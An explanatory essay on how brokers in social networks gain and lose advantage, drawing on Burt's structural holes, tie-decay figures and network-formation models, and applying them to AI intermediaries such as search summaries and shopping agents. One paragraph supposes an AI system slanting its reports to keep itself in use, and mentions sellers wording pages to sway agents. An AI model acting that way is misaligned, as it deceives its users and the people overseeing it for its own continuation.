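# How long an AI intermediary could keep its power: checking it, going around it, and the decay of broker advantage

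## What gives a broker its advantage, and how can that advantage end?

In the study of social networks, a broker is someone who links people or organisations that have no direct contact with each other. Wholesalers and literary agents do this for a living. Others do it informally, such as the only engineer in a company who has lunch with the sales team. Much of the research is about why people in such positions tend to earn more and are promoted faster than their colleagues. More recent work is about how long the advantage lasts.

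AI systems have begun to occupy similar positions. They summarise web pages for readers, condense a manager's mail, and shop or negotiate for customers. To judge whether they would keep the power that this position gives them, or lose it as many human brokers seem to, we first need to know what that power consists of.

Ada grows apples, and Ben makes cider in a town two hours away. They have never spoken, and only Ruth, a fruit dealer, deals with both of them. Ruth is the broker, and Ada and Ben are the parties. The sociologist Ronald Burt named this kind of missing link between two people a structural hole. Ruth's relationships with Ada and Ben span the hole and are called bridging ties. Ada and Ben may know of each other. *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) explains that people on either side of a hole are busy with their own affairs and pay no attention to what happens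 on the other side.

### Hearing early, and deciding who hears what

Ruth's position benefits her in two ways. The first is that she hears news early and from both sides. If hail damages the orchards in August, Ada tells Ruth days before the news reaches Ben, and if Ben lands a large supermarket order, Ruth knows before Ada does. Burt derives this from a common finding that information circulates within groups before it circulates between them, so even news that eventually reaches everybody reaches some people first. He illustrates this with a small network containing two managers, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's contacts are all in one group, while Robert's are spread across three. Robert therefore scores 47.0 on betweenness, roughly the share of other people's indirect connections that run through a given person, while James scores 5.2.

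Ruth also controls what each side learns. She can tell Ada that demand is weak and tell Ben that apples are scarce, and neither can easily catch her because they would have to compare notes. Burt uses an old Latin term, *tertius gaudens* (the third who benefits), for a broker who profits by passing on information, whether accurate, ambiguous or distorted. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020) reviews 170 studies and treats access and control as separate mechanisms, though a broker can have both. The two can require different contacts. A broker learns most from people who know different things, but can play two people off against each other only if they offer the same thing, like two vendors competing for one contract.

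Suppose Ruth pays Ada £300 a tonne and charges Ben £420. Haulage, spoilage and her own time cost her £70 a tonne. The remaining £50 is her broker's rent, which is what she gains from her position beyond the cost of her service.

Ruth can't be sure of keeping even that £50. In *Brokers and Competitive Advantage*, Ryall and Sorenson (2007) use game theory to work out when a broker can count on a profit. They find that if everyone's relationships stay fixed, a broker has an advantage only if it has no substitutes, links more than two parties, and has no commitments that lock it into one pattern of exchange. Ruth links only two, a grower and a buyer. The sale can't happen without all three of them, so Ada or Ben can hold out for the £50 just as she can. Once she knows a second grower, she can threaten to leave Ada out.

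There is a lot of evidence that brokers do better. Kwon and colleagues list studies linking brokerage to higher pay, better evaluations and faster promotion. Results for the parties that brokers connect are more mixed. Some get better jobs through a broker, and others mainly pay the broker's rent. But most research on structural holes relies on a single index, which Burt devised and called constraint. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* simulated more than 80,000 networks, replicated two earlier studies, and concluded that the index mostly measures how many contacts a person has and how evenly that person divides dealings among them. A structural hole is a gap between contacts who don't know each other, but the index barely measures whether they do. The paper takes no position on whether Burt's theory is true. Still, the theory has less support than the number of studies suggests, and some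 of what looks like a broker's advantage may be the ordinary advantage of having plenty of alternatives.

### Five endings

Suppose Ruth gets busy and stops ringing Ben, and a year later they have lost touch. This is lapse, the end of a bridging tie itself. Ada and Ben are still strangers, and now they have no route to each other.

Or suppose Ada and Ben meet at a trade fair and start talking. If both keep dealing with Ruth, this is closure. She still drives the lorry and covers her £70, but she can no longer tell them different stories about the harvest, and she will find it hard to justify the £50 to two people who know both prices. Kwon and colleagues judge that a broker's positional advantages largely disappear once all three know each other, although the broker may stay useful by making more effort to learn about the other two than they make to learn about each other.

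Brokers sometimes close the gap they bridge by introducing the people on either side. Burt's *Reinforced structural holes* (2015) gives the example of a hostess at a cocktail party who introduces two guests and moves on. Quintane and Carnabuci's *How Do Brokers Broker?* (2016) used email records from a medium-sized firm and found that brokers working through their long-term ties were more likely than other colleagues to help people exchange information directly. When they dealt with people outside that circle, they more often carried the information themselves. In the model in Siedlarek's *Making Friends Meet* (2022), a broker may give up rent by introducing two parties, and so has a reason to keep them apart.

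If Ada and Ben connect and then drop Ruth, that is disintermediation. She loses the haulage work as well as the rent. She also stops hearing from either of them, so she no longer gets news early.

Researchers often call all of this decay, which obscures the difference between losing a tie and losing the hole it bridged. Kwon and colleagues' discussion of decay covers both Burt's four-year study of bankers, whose bridging ties vanished quickly, and a study of maturing industries, where bridging ties multiplied until they filled the space between clusters of firms. The loss of a tie doesn't show whether the parties it bridged ever met. If the tie lapsed, the hole remains and somebody else can bridge it, whereas closure or disintermediation removes the hole. Using a decay rate to estimate how long a broker's power lasts therefore requires knowing which of these events was counted.

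A rival can end Ruth's advantage even if Ada and Ben remain strangers and Ruth keeps her ties to both. Suppose a second dealer, Sam, gets to know Ada and Ben and offers Ada £320. Ruth and Sam may then outbid each other until the rent is gone. ESMT Berlin's *Exclusive brokerage and organizational performance in market crises* represents a position like Ruth's original one as an open triangle, and one like hers after Sam arrives as a diamond. It reports that only the triangle gave firms an advantage in a crisis. The experiments in *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks* (Choi et al., 2023) point the same way. Groups of 10, 50 and 100 people formed trading networks. When brokers could earn only if they were on every path between two traders, the stable networks consisted of interlocking loops, which give traders a second route, and earnings stayed fairly equal.

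A broker can also lose its advantage while every relationship stays in place. Ada starts reading a published apple price and uses it to discount Ruth's claim that demand is terrible. This is verification, which means checking what a broker says against another source while still using the broker. Ruth still hears things early, but what she says influences Ada less than before. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, cites the theoretical argument that a broker who proved untrustworthy would lose the benefits of the position. It also describes a study of Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms in which go-betweens came across as more trustworthy than other people. If that holds more widely, the parties may be slow to start checking what a broker tells them.

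### AI systems in the middle

An AI intermediary is an AI system through which one party learns about, communicates with or deals with another. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines intermediaries as go-betweens, and singles out algorithmic ones because they can monitor the relations they mediate and reshape them as they go. Its broad category includes search engines, messaging apps and dating apps. Four narrower cases cover most of what matters for the comparison with Ruth.

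The most widely used AI intermediary is the search summary, a few generated paragraphs that stand between a reader and the people who wrote the web pages it draws on. Google's version, AI Overviews, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

An assistant that summarizes a manager's mail stands between her and her colleagues. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes a feature that summarizes threads with dozens of replies, and Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) describes a search bar that can answer a question such as which performance improvements a colleague mentioned. A manager who has stopped opening the threads is no longer attending to what is in them. Because Burt's definition depends on attention, this is a structural hole even though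 she could walk down the corridor and ask. Unlike Ruth, the assistant may even help to create the hole it bridges.

A shopping or negotiating agent acts between a buyer and sellers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people might want one because it may search with less effort than they can, and because bargainers often do better by sending somebody less desperate for a deal. Results so far are uneven. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran 1,000 trials in each product category, shuffling the products' positions every time, and found that the market shares of competing fitness watches or staplers depended on which AI model did the buying. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier research in which negotiating agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

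The remaining case is a firm-wide knowledge assistant, which employees consult about things their colleagues know. *Rethinking Knowledge Brokerage* (Wohlschlegel, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) studied one in the research and development department of a large science and technology company. In its preliminary findings, the assistant helped people recall simple facts and approach human experts. It also gave them a simulated counterpart to talk things over with.

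Ruth hears the news, decides what to pass on and keeps the £50. With an AI intermediary, different parties can fill these roles. The system handles the information, a company operates the system and may collect whatever rent there is, and outsiders write much of the material the system receives. It therefore takes more care to work out who gains when something goes wrong between the source and the recipient.

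Distortion means any omission, slant, delay or invention by which a broker changes what passes through it. A mail assistant might leave out the one reply that objected to a plan, make the objection sound milder than it was, mention it only after the manager had signed, or attribute to somebody a view that nobody expressed. The definition is deliberately wide, and it covers even an ordinary summary of forty emails, which has to leave things out. Most distortion is presumably harmless, but it is troubling when it changes what the reader goes on to do.

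Unlike Ruth, who misleads Ada deliberately, an AI intermediary can distort information without anyone intending it. Cristofaro et al. (2026) argue that generative AI can shape how a firm frames a question, what it counts as evidence and what it prioritises, even though the system has no formal authority, intentions or accountability. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a more detailed case, in which a platform gives the most prominent places on the page to the sellers who bid most. The shopping agent has a primacy bias, meaning it tends to favour what it sees first, so it leans towards those sellers' goods. This benefits the platform and the high bidders at the shopper's expense, and the platform need not understand why it works.

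Distortion can also be deliberate. An operator could tune a search summary to favour its own products. An outsider, such as a seller, could word a product page to sway the agents that read it. A system that had acquired an aim of its own, such as staying in use, could slant its reports to further that aim. This last possibility is the most speculative, and also the closest to Ruth. Somebody who distorts on purpose can stick to matters that nobody is likely to check, whereas an unintended bias can also affect matters that people do check. But an unintended bias may be the same for every user of a model, in which case users would not discover it by comparing answers.

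### Would a tie to an AI service lapse?

Kwon and colleagues gather mostly social explanations for why bridging ties between people lapse. Many of these ties are weak to begin with, and people let them go. A broker can feel torn between two sides that want different things. The parties may come to suspect that the broker is taking too much. And because the broker and the parties move in different circles, they often have no mutual friend to help them reconcile after a quarrel.

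Not much of this carries over to an AI service. A manager can ignore her mail assistant all summer and still use it as before. A shopping agent may have a conflict of interest if sellers pay its operator, but it will not quit because of the strain. Suspicion does carry over, because users can come to think that a service is working against them. Subscriptions also end, and companies withdraw products. Even so, lapse looks like a smaller threat to an AI intermediary than to Ruth. If so, using the rate of decay that researchers measured in bankers' friendships could badly underestimate how long an AI intermediary keeps its place.

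In that case, a broker's advantage would end mostly through closure, disintermediation, rivals or verification. These all take more effort than lapse. A tie can lapse because everyone was busy, but for the others Ada and Ben have to meet, Sam has to go into business, or Ada has to look up the price. AI intermediaries could make some of these steps easier, as the research assistant did when it helped staff to approach an expert. But when staff used the same assistant as a simulated counterpart, they had less reason to look for a real one.

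## How long do bridging ties and brokerage positions last?

In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Ronald Burt used four years of data on bankers in one organisation to measure how quickly their bridging ties ended. Nine in ten were gone a year later. Bankers with more experience of such ties lost them more slowly, but at that overall rate a position like Ruth's would probably not last long.

Other researchers have found bridging ties that last much longer, and brokers who keep their standing as they lose old ties and form new ones. The findings differ partly because researchers define the end of a tie or a brokerage position differently.

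### What the bankers' figure counts

In *Bridge Decay*, Burt counts a bridging tie as gone once it no longer appears in bankers' yearly evaluations of their colleagues. *The Network Structure of Social Capital* describes these evaluations in a passage on investment officers who appear to be the same bankers. Each year the officers named the colleagues with whom they had had substantial or frequent business dealings, and rated how productive it was to work with each. The firm used only the average rating, which it considered when deciding bonuses and promotions. Burt used the names to map who worked with whom.

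That is a demanding test for a tie. Suppose two bankers in different divisions work on a merger in the spring and name each other at the end of the year. If they share no deal the next year, neither may name the other, and the tie counts as gone even if they still have lunch and swap news. A broker who mainly wants to get news early may have lost very little in that case.

We also can't tell from a missing name whether the tie lapsed or the parties connected and cut the broker out. If they connected but both kept their ties to the broker, no name goes missing, so a count of unreported ties doesn't include that closure. The nine in ten therefore measures lost ties, and an unknown share of those ended because the parties connected.

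*Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts in a large scale communication network* (2011) points out that ties inside a triangle of mutual contacts should be less likely to decay than ties outside one, and credits Burt with some of the evidence. If that is right, triangles can make up a growing share of a network because the ties outside them lapse first, so a growing share doesn't by itself show that people have been meeting.

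The slower decay among experienced bankers has at least two possible explanations. They may have learned how to maintain relationships without the help of mutual friends. Or their jobs may have required them to keep working with the same distant colleagues, which would explain both their experience and why their ties lasted. Only the first explanation would give newcomers much reason to hope that practice will help.

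### From a yearly loss to a half-life

A figure such as "nine in ten gone in a year" is hard to compare with one from a study that checked every month or quarter. The usual solution is to convert each figure to a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a tie or position that has lasted so far will end.

The simplest assumption is that this rate never changes, so a bridging tie in its third year is as likely to end soon as one that began last week. If the rate is λ per year, the share of ties still alive after *t* years is e^(−λt). By Burt's figure, this share is 0.1 after one year, so λ is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 per year. Unlike a probability, λ can exceed 1, because it applies at each moment only to the ties that remain, and their number keeps falling. At this rate, about 17% of the surviving ties end each month.

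The half-life is the time after which half of the ties are gone. At a constant rate it is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by λ, so here it is 0.693 / 2.303, or 0.30 years (about 3.6 months).

The constant rate is a convenient assumption, but it is probably wrong for relationships. Many ties end soon after they begin, and those that survive the first months may be much more likely to last. In one simple curve of this kind, the share of ties surviving after *t* years is 0.1 raised to the power √*t*. This curve and the constant-rate curve both give 10% after one year but differ at all other times after the start, so we can't tell which is right from a single yearly figure like Burt's.

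| Time since the ties began | Still alive, constant rate | Still alive, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 51% |
| 1 year | 10% | 10% |
| 2 years | 1% | 3.9% |
| 4 years | 0.01% | 1% |

With the falling rate, half of the ties are gone in about a month, compared with 3.6 months at a constant rate. Yet a hundred times as many ties survive for four years. A tie that has already lasted three years has a 54% chance of lasting a fourth, compared with 10% at a constant rate. A half-life of 3.6 months could thus be too long for a typical new tie and far too short for an established one. The established ties matter most if a few old relationships bring in most of a broker's income.

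The bankers' ties were presumably not all new when Burt first recorded them, either, and some may have been years old. His 10% would then be an average over ties of different ages, so we can't tell from it how a five-year-old tie would fare.

The decay rate might fall as ties age for two reasons. Ties may become safer with age, because people who have got through a difficult project together trust each other more. Or each tie may have its own fixed rate from the start, and the average falls because the fragile ties disappear first. Both explanations can produce the same curve, but in the second case, a broker who keeps a fragile tie for another year doesn't make it any more likely to last.

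### Phone ties that last

Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (*Investigating and Modeling the Dynamics of Long Ties*, 2021) could try to separate these explanations because they could see ties begin. They used two years of phone records, divided into quarters, and classified each tie by its range, which is the number of steps in the shortest route between the two people if the tie is removed. If they have a mutual contact, the range is 2. A range of 6 or more means that they are in very different parts of the network and almost nothing else connects them.

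In every later quarter, the ties with the longest range were the most likely to survive. We would expect them to end first if bridging ties decay quickly. Ties with a range of 2 were the next most likely to survive, and those with a range of 3 or 4 ended fastest.

This contradicts Burt less than it seems to. A tie between two people with no mutual contact is a bridge by the ordinary definition, whether its range is 3 or 10. Inside one firm, nearly everybody is only a few steps from everybody else, so most of the bankers' bridges probably had a range of 3 or 4. Bridges of that range also ended quickly among the phone users. The studies also used different tests of whether a tie had lasted. Lyu and colleagues required only one call or text in a quarter, while Burt's bankers had to remember the dealings as substantial or frequent.

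The phone records gave little support to the idea that sorting alone explains the surviving long ties. New long ties began with fewer calls than new short ones, yet those with the longest range were the most likely of all new ties to survive. If sorting alone were the explanation, most new long ties should have ended quickly, leaving only an exceptional few. People with few friends, who might take more care of the ones they have, did have more long ties. But Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern among people with similar numbers of contacts.

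Their own explanation is that a long tie brings information or skills that a person can't get closer to home, so both people work harder to keep it. A model they built on that assumption partly reproduces the persistence. Another possibility is that some of these ties are between old school friends who live far apart.

 Such friends might ring each other for life without either of them brokering anything.

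In the same records, 36% of the longest ties that survived into the next quarter had gained a mutual contact, while about half still had a range of 5 or more. The share with a range of 5 or more was 38% among those that still existed in the fourth quarter and 52% among those that did in the eighth. This share would not have risen if the gaps were closing slowly and permanently. Ties to mutual contacts can also lapse, which reopens the gap.

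### Following all three parties

To learn whether a broker's position ended because the parties connected, a researcher has to track the parties as well as the broker. In *Network Stability*, Kumar and Zaheer (2022) did this for alliances between biopharmaceutical firms, looking from the parties' side. A broker firm with two partners can often combine what it learns from both, while each partner can draw on much less of what the other two know. They argue that this inequity makes the arrangement unstable.

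*Network Stability* covers 260 brokers and 517 other firms from 1985 to 2005. The data contain 53,377 triad-years, each being one broker and two parties observed for one year, or roughly 2,500 triads in an average year. The statistical model estimates the chance that a triad which has lasted until a given year ends in that year. It suits events that can happen on any day but are recorded only once a year. The results supported the argument that brokerage is more likely to end when opportunities are more unequal. Geographic distance weakened this effect.

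A result of this kind shows which of two triads is likely to end sooner, but not how long either will last. If inequity raised the hazard rate by a quarter, for example, a position's half-life would fall from four years to 3.2 years, or from four months to 3.2 months. The proportional effect is the same, but the first broker would have years to profit from the position and the second would have only months.

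*Network Stability* treats brokerage as something that persists or decays. *Brokerage Evolution in Innovation Contexts* (2021) also distinguishes between brokerage that ends in closure and brokerage that ends in disintermediation, which could not be done with Burt's records. It uses patents from 41 Chinese organisations to study brokerage between inventors. If two inventors have each patented with a third, and all three later share a patent, the triangle has closed. If the two patent together without the third, they have disintermediated the broker. The study considers how formal hierarchy, the inventors' other contacts and differences in their knowledge affect the outcome. However, patents record only the collaborations that produced one, so two inventors who talk every day could appear unconnected.

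There is more evidence about what happens after the parties meet. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Academic match-makers in sociology*, examined the publications of 2.7 million authors who had written at least one paper in sociology. They define a match-maker as someone who had written with each of two colleagues separately and then joined both on the pair's first paper together. After excluding papers with more than one possible match-maker, they had 56,066 match-makers and 114,526 papers.

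Chen and colleagues then counted the later papers of pairs introduced by 2015. They considered a match-maker abandoned if the pair wrote more of these papers without the match-maker than with them. About half of match-makers were abandoned, whether the introduction came early or late in a career. The pair's first paper without the match-maker generally appeared about two years after their first paper with them. Since research takes time to reach print, the pair had probably begun working without the match-maker well before that.

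The paper also reports that nearly all match-makers experience abandonment, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of one half. Perhaps the larger figure covers whole careers and the smaller one covers single introductions. But there are only about two papers per match-maker, and if each of two introductions had an even chance of ending in abandonment, a quarter of match-makers would never experience it. The figure of one half is more useful to a broker thinking about one pair, but it may include cases where one of the two colleagues is still writing with the match-maker on something else, which isn't really abandonment. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether a match-maker lost a place on the next project or didn't want one.

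They also compared the real records with a version that shuffled authors among papers, keeping each author's number of papers and each paper's number of authors the same. Real pairs left the match-maker out of a smaller share of their later papers than the shuffled pairs did. So scholars who no longer need an introduction still seem to want to work with the match-maker, at least some of the time. The brokers in this study did the work alongside the people they introduced, so they are more like Ruth with her lorry than a dealer who only quotes prices.

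How a bridge ends can also change with circumstances, even among the same people. *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2022) studied email among 2,834 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers at MIT before and after the campus closed in March 2020. It distinguished bridges that ended by closure, because the two people gained a mutual contact, from those that lapsed because people dropped the tie. The shift was towards closure until the end of that spring semester, but towards lapse in the longer term. A study of only one of these periods could therefore have misjudged which was the main threat to bridges.

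Closure doesn't always increase over time. *Fragmentation of a longitudinal population-scale social network* (2026), which follows the population of the Netherlands from 2010 to 2021, found that the average number of connections per person stayed stable while the clustering coefficient, a measure of how often a person's contacts are connected to each other, fell by around 7%. Burt's chapter, by contrast, describes the clique, in which everyone knows everyone, as the natural result when people leave their networks untended. The Dutch trend is national, so it doesn't show what happened to any one broker.

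### Brokers who replace their ties

A banker who loses nine of ten bridging ties in a year may still be a broker, because nine new ones could replace them. Burt's chapter gives some reason to think this happens. Officers whose networks spanned more structural holes received larger bonuses than their rank and seniority would predict, and the association continued over the next three years. If these are the same bankers who lost bridges at that rate, hardly any of their original bridges would have lasted that long. Burt's constraint index, on which the result rests, partly depends on the number of contacts, but that number doesn't seem to explain the result. Having more contacts made no difference to these officers' bonuses once Burt allowed for how closely the contacts were connected to each other and how far they centred on one person. It seems that officers whose contacts had little to do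 with each other kept doing well while the people in their networks changed.

Keeping a position in this way depends on a supply of new ties. When MIT closed its campus, the number of new bridges appearing each weekday fell by 38.7%, while the total number of bridges fell by only 6.2%. Carmody and colleagues found that new ties dropped most clearly between people from different laboratories less than 150 metres apart, who would otherwise have met by chance. People kept writing to much the same colleagues from week to week. A broker who was gaining fewer new ties could therefore look secure for some time, because most of the old ones would still be there.

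*When Unconnected Others Connect* (2012) tests a harder case, in which a broker's previously unconnected partners all meet at once. It follows 95 firms in the aircraft, airline, chemical and energy industries that joined multi-partner alliances through industry-sponsored online marketplaces. Firms with more brokerage before the alliance were more likely to remain influential and keep their degree of brokerage afterwards, even though they had the most to lose if brokerage depended only on keeping particular firms apart. They may have had a talent for finding new gaps, or they may have been large firms that everyone wanted to deal with anyway. In either case, they kept their standing, although the particular gaps they had once bridged may well have closed.

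Careers in science show a similar pattern. Bachmann, Espín-Noboa and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative advantage of brokerage in physics*, found that physicists who brokered early in their careers did more of it later, and that the more successful ones did so at increasing rates. *Bridging Through Absence* (2026) found that researchers who came back after a break did much of their bridging in a burst around the year of their return, while those who had never left bridged at a moderate, steady rate. Measuring the returners in that year alone would overestimate how much they usually bridge.

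Some brokers don't need to replace their ties, because a bridge can be strong, although people tend to assume it is weak when there are no mutual friends to hold it together. Burt and Sonja Opper (2024) connect strong bridges with *guanxi*, the Chinese term for personal relationships that carry trust and obligation. They trace this strength to relational embedding, meaning the tie rests on the history between two people rather than on shared friends. Such a tie could last for decades with the structural hole still open. Dahlander and McFarland (2013), in *Ties That Last*, also treat keeping a relationship as separate from forming one, using 15 years of research collaborations at Stanford. We may therefore learn little about old ties from a study of mostly new ones.

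A broker's position can become less valuable even if the broker keeps both ties and the two parties remain unconnected. In academic research, the returns to brokerage fall as a field matures. Early on, two groups may use different methods and barely know of each other's results, so someone who works with both has a lot to share between them. Twenty years later, their students have probably read the same textbooks. If the groups have still never written a paper together, a count of ties or triads would show the broker's position as unchanged.

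## Why do some structural holes close while others stay open?

The rate at which brokers lose their ties doesn't explain why people keep some ties and drop others. Economists and sociologists have studied this question by imagining a group in which everyone understands the advantages of brokerage and chooses their ties accordingly. Everyone in such a group would rather be in Ruth's position than pay her. Two models built on this idea reach opposite results. In one, a single broker comes to connect everyone else and keeps that position, while in the other nobody is likely to keep an advantage for long.

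### A broker between everybody

Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, assume that any two people who can reach each other, directly or through others, create a surplus of 1. If Ada and Ben deal directly, each gets 1/2. If every route between them runs through Ruth, each of the three gets 1/3. If another route avoids her, she gets nothing, because the go-betweens on the two routes undercut each other until none of them earns anything.

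Maintaining a tie takes the same amount, *c*, from each of the two people in it. By connecting directly, Ada and Ben would each go from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. They will connect if *c* is below 1/6 and leave the hole open if it is above.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, Ruth has a tie to each of the other 99, who have no ties among themselves. Network researchers call this a star and the person in the middle a hub. If each person pays *c* = 0.4 per tie, each of the 99 ends up with 32.8, because one tie to Ruth gives them access to everybody. Ruth ends up with about 1,627. If Ada, one of the 99, connected directly with the other 98, she would save 16.3 in payments to Ruth but spend 39.2 on ties.

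A second hub would be a much cheaper way around Ruth. If everyone also had a tie to Sam, Ruth would no longer be indispensable, and each of the others would save 16.3 for the cost of one tie. But Sam would have to pay for 98 new ties. He would save 16.3 too, but he would earn nothing as a go-between because competition with Ruth would drive the price to zero. Overall, he would lose about 23. The others would gladly pay him to add the ties, but the model doesn't allow such payments.

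Goyal and Vega-Redondo prove that in a large group, the star is the only network that survives their test if *c*, the cost of a tie to each person in it, is between 1/6 and 1/2. A network survives if any change a person could make to their ties, alone or with one other person, would leave at least one of them worse off. Above 1/2, a group with no ties can survive too, because the first tie would cost each person more than it brings. The hub's ties in a star cost it more than they bring only when *c* exceeds 1/2 + (*n* − 2)/6, where *n* is the number of people. For 100 people, that is about 16.8.

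In a ring, everyone has two neighbours and nobody is indispensable. But two people on opposite sides can connect and each drop an old tie, which turns the ring into a line with them near the middle. They then earn more as go-betweens than they pay to others. This takes some trust, because each would do better by keeping the tie they had agreed to drop. Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that if people foresee this, a large ring can survive. They also argue that if ties occasionally vanish by accident, a broken ring can turn into a star, which will withstand later accidents. The loss of ties threatens individual brokers, but it could therefore also help to create a hub.

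### When everyone wants unconnected contacts

Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt reached the opposite result in *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008). The people in their model don't bargain over a surplus. They each try to get the lowest score they can on Burt's constraint index:

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ + Σ_q *p*ᵢ_q *p*_qⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s ties that go to contact *j*. The inner sum covers *i*'s other contacts, *q*, and adds an amount for each one who also has a tie to *j*. If Ruth deals with both Ada and Ben, and they deal with each other, part of her tie to Ben counts as further dependence on Ada. Squaring the totals gives extra weight to heavy dependence on one contact.

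Suppose Ruth has four contacts who don't know each other. Each accounts for 1/4 of her ties, so her constraint is 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. Now Ada and Ben connect. Half of Ben's ties go to Ada, so Ada's term becomes 1/4 + (1/4 × 1/2), or 3/8. Ben's term also becomes 3/8. Ruth's constraint rises to 2 × (3/8)² + 2 × (1/4)², or 13/32.

Ada's constraint was 1 while Ruth was her only contact. Adding Ben as a second contact lowers it to 61/64, and Ben's constraint falls by the same amount. This small improvement is enough to make them connect, because the model has no penalty for forming ties. If Ruth had only two or three contacts, the new tie would raise Ada's and Ben's constraint, so they would leave the hole open. By this measure, a broker with few contacts is therefore safer than one with many.

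Buskens and van de Rijt look for networks that are pairwise stable, meaning that nobody would gain by dropping a tie and no two people could add a tie that helps at least one of them without hurting the other. In one such network, ten people are split into two groups of five, and each person has ties to everyone in the other group but to nobody in their own. Each person's constraint is 0.20. Adding a tie within a group would raise it to about 0.30 for the two people involved, and dropping a tie would raise it to at least 0.25.

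This network still has 20 structural holes, one for each pair within a group. But each pair has five possible go-betweens, so none of them can charge much. The holes stay open while the advantage of bridging them disappears, much as Ruth's rent did when Sam started dealing with Ada and Ben.

Some pairwise stable networks are unequal. If two people are each tied to the same eight others, and there are no other ties, the two have a constraint of 1/8 and the eight have 1/2, yet nobody can improve their score by changing one tie. But in Buskens and van de Rijt's simulations, the most common stable networks spread the benefits evenly. One likely reason is that there are many more ways to divide people into two groups of similar size than into two of very different sizes. Ten people can form groups of five and five or four and six in 336 ways, but groups of two and eight in only 45. Cabau and Tenev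 (2026), in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception*, take the result to mean that nobody can keep a structural advantage in the long run.

### Why the models disagree

The two models disagree largely because they assume different costs for ties. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a star network lasts only if a direct tie costs each person more than 1/6. If ties were free, as they are in Buskens and van de Rijt's model, the people around the hub would start connecting with each other in both models.

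The models also differ in what people want. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's star, Ada pays Ruth but benefits from the access Ruth gives her to 98 other people. The constraint index doesn't count people Ada can reach only through Ruth, so Ruth looks like a contact on whom Ada depends too much. A model in which people minimise constraint therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for using a broker. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* also found that the index mostly reflects the number of contacts, so the people in Buskens and van de Rijt's model may partly be adding contacts just to have more of them.

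Whether structural holes close also depends on how much of the network people can see. In Cabau and Tenev's model, people gain only from being indispensable to others, and they care about their share of all the indispensable positions. If everyone sees the whole network, at most one person gains in a pairwise stable network, as the center does in a star.

When people see less of the network, they can misjudge their position in it. Cabau and Tenev describe five people in a line. The person in the middle has 0.4 of the total gain and the two beside them have 0.3 each, but if everyone sees only their direct contacts, all three believe they have all of it. Similarly, the hubs of two separate stars have no reason to connect if neither can see the other's star.

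In Cabau and Tenev's model, a hub can also keep its position when many pairs bypass it. Suppose ten people around a hub form two groups of five, and everyone within each group connects directly. The 20 pairs within the groups no longer need the hub, but it is still the only route for the 25 pairs split between the groups. The network is stable partly because people in this model lose nothing by going through a hub. Ada and Ben would have more reason to bypass the hub completely, because they want their share of Ruth's £50.

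### When the broker makes the introduction

If Ruth were willing to introduce Ada and Ben, they might not need to find each other at a trade fair. Siedlarek includes this choice in a model of network formation. An introduction makes a new tie easier to form because somebody both parties trust can vouch for them, as happened among the New York clothing firms he gives as an example. The broker must agree to make the introduction, and the parties can offer money or a later favour in return.

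For example, suppose a direct tie between Ada and Ben is worth 1 to them in total, and forming it would cost them 0.7 by themselves or 0.15 with Ruth's introduction. Their connection through Ruth is worth 0.8, of which she keeps a third, leaving them 0.53. Forming a tie by themselves would leave them only 0.3, so it isn't worthwhile. With an introduction they would have 0.85, a gain of 0.32, while Ruth would lose 0.27. They could pay her 0.27 and still be 0.05 better off, so all three should agree to the introduction.

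The size of Ruth's rent doesn't affect whether introducing Ada to Ben leaves the three of them better off in total. If the rent is larger, Ruth loses more from the introduction, but Ada and Ben save exactly that much more and can compensate her. So if the three can bargain freely, the broker's wish to keep the rent doesn't by itself explain why the hole stays open.

Other people can change this result. Suppose Cleo, a second cider maker, knows Ruth and Ben but can reach Ada only through Ruth. Once Ada and Ben have met, Ada can also reach Cleo through Ben, so Ruth loses another 0.27 of rent. Ada and Cleo each save half of that. Ada could give her half to Ruth, but Cleo isn't part of the deal. The introduction would now leave Ruth, Ada and Ben about 0.08 worse off in total, so it doesn't happen. Siedlarek finds that brokers in stable networks can keep bridging groups whose members are closely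 connected to each other. The introductions that don't happen are the ones that would link those groups.

In practice, Ruth and her contacts may also fail to agree on a price. Ada can't judge what an introduction to Ben is worth until she has met him, and by then she has little reason to pay. This problem doesn't arise in the model, where everyone knows what each tie is worth.

### What people do in experiments

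A laboratory experiment by Choi, Galeotti and Goyal gives some support to the division of surplus in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model. Participants had fixed positions in a trading network and chose what to charge. *Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading* describes the game as an extension of one in which two people each demand part of a sum and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that sum. According to Siedlarek, intermediaries who were on every path between a buyer and a seller took a large share of the surplus, while those whom traders could avoid earned close to nothing.

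Indispensable traders may be rare in large networks. *Trading in Complex Networks* reports pricing experiments in which people's position in a large network did not have an important effect on what they charged. If most traders have competitors on other routes, their positions may matter less.

When people choose their own ties, the network they form depends on what the experimenters reward. In the experiment described earlier, people built interlocking loops when only indispensable traders earned rents. *Brokerage* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2022) compares this with a rule that pays people for being on the shortest routes, even when longer ones exist. Under that rule, the stable networks had one or more hubs with a disproportionate share of the ties. As the groups grew, inequality in earnings rose sharply, but people remained only a few steps apart, whereas routes in the loops grew longer.

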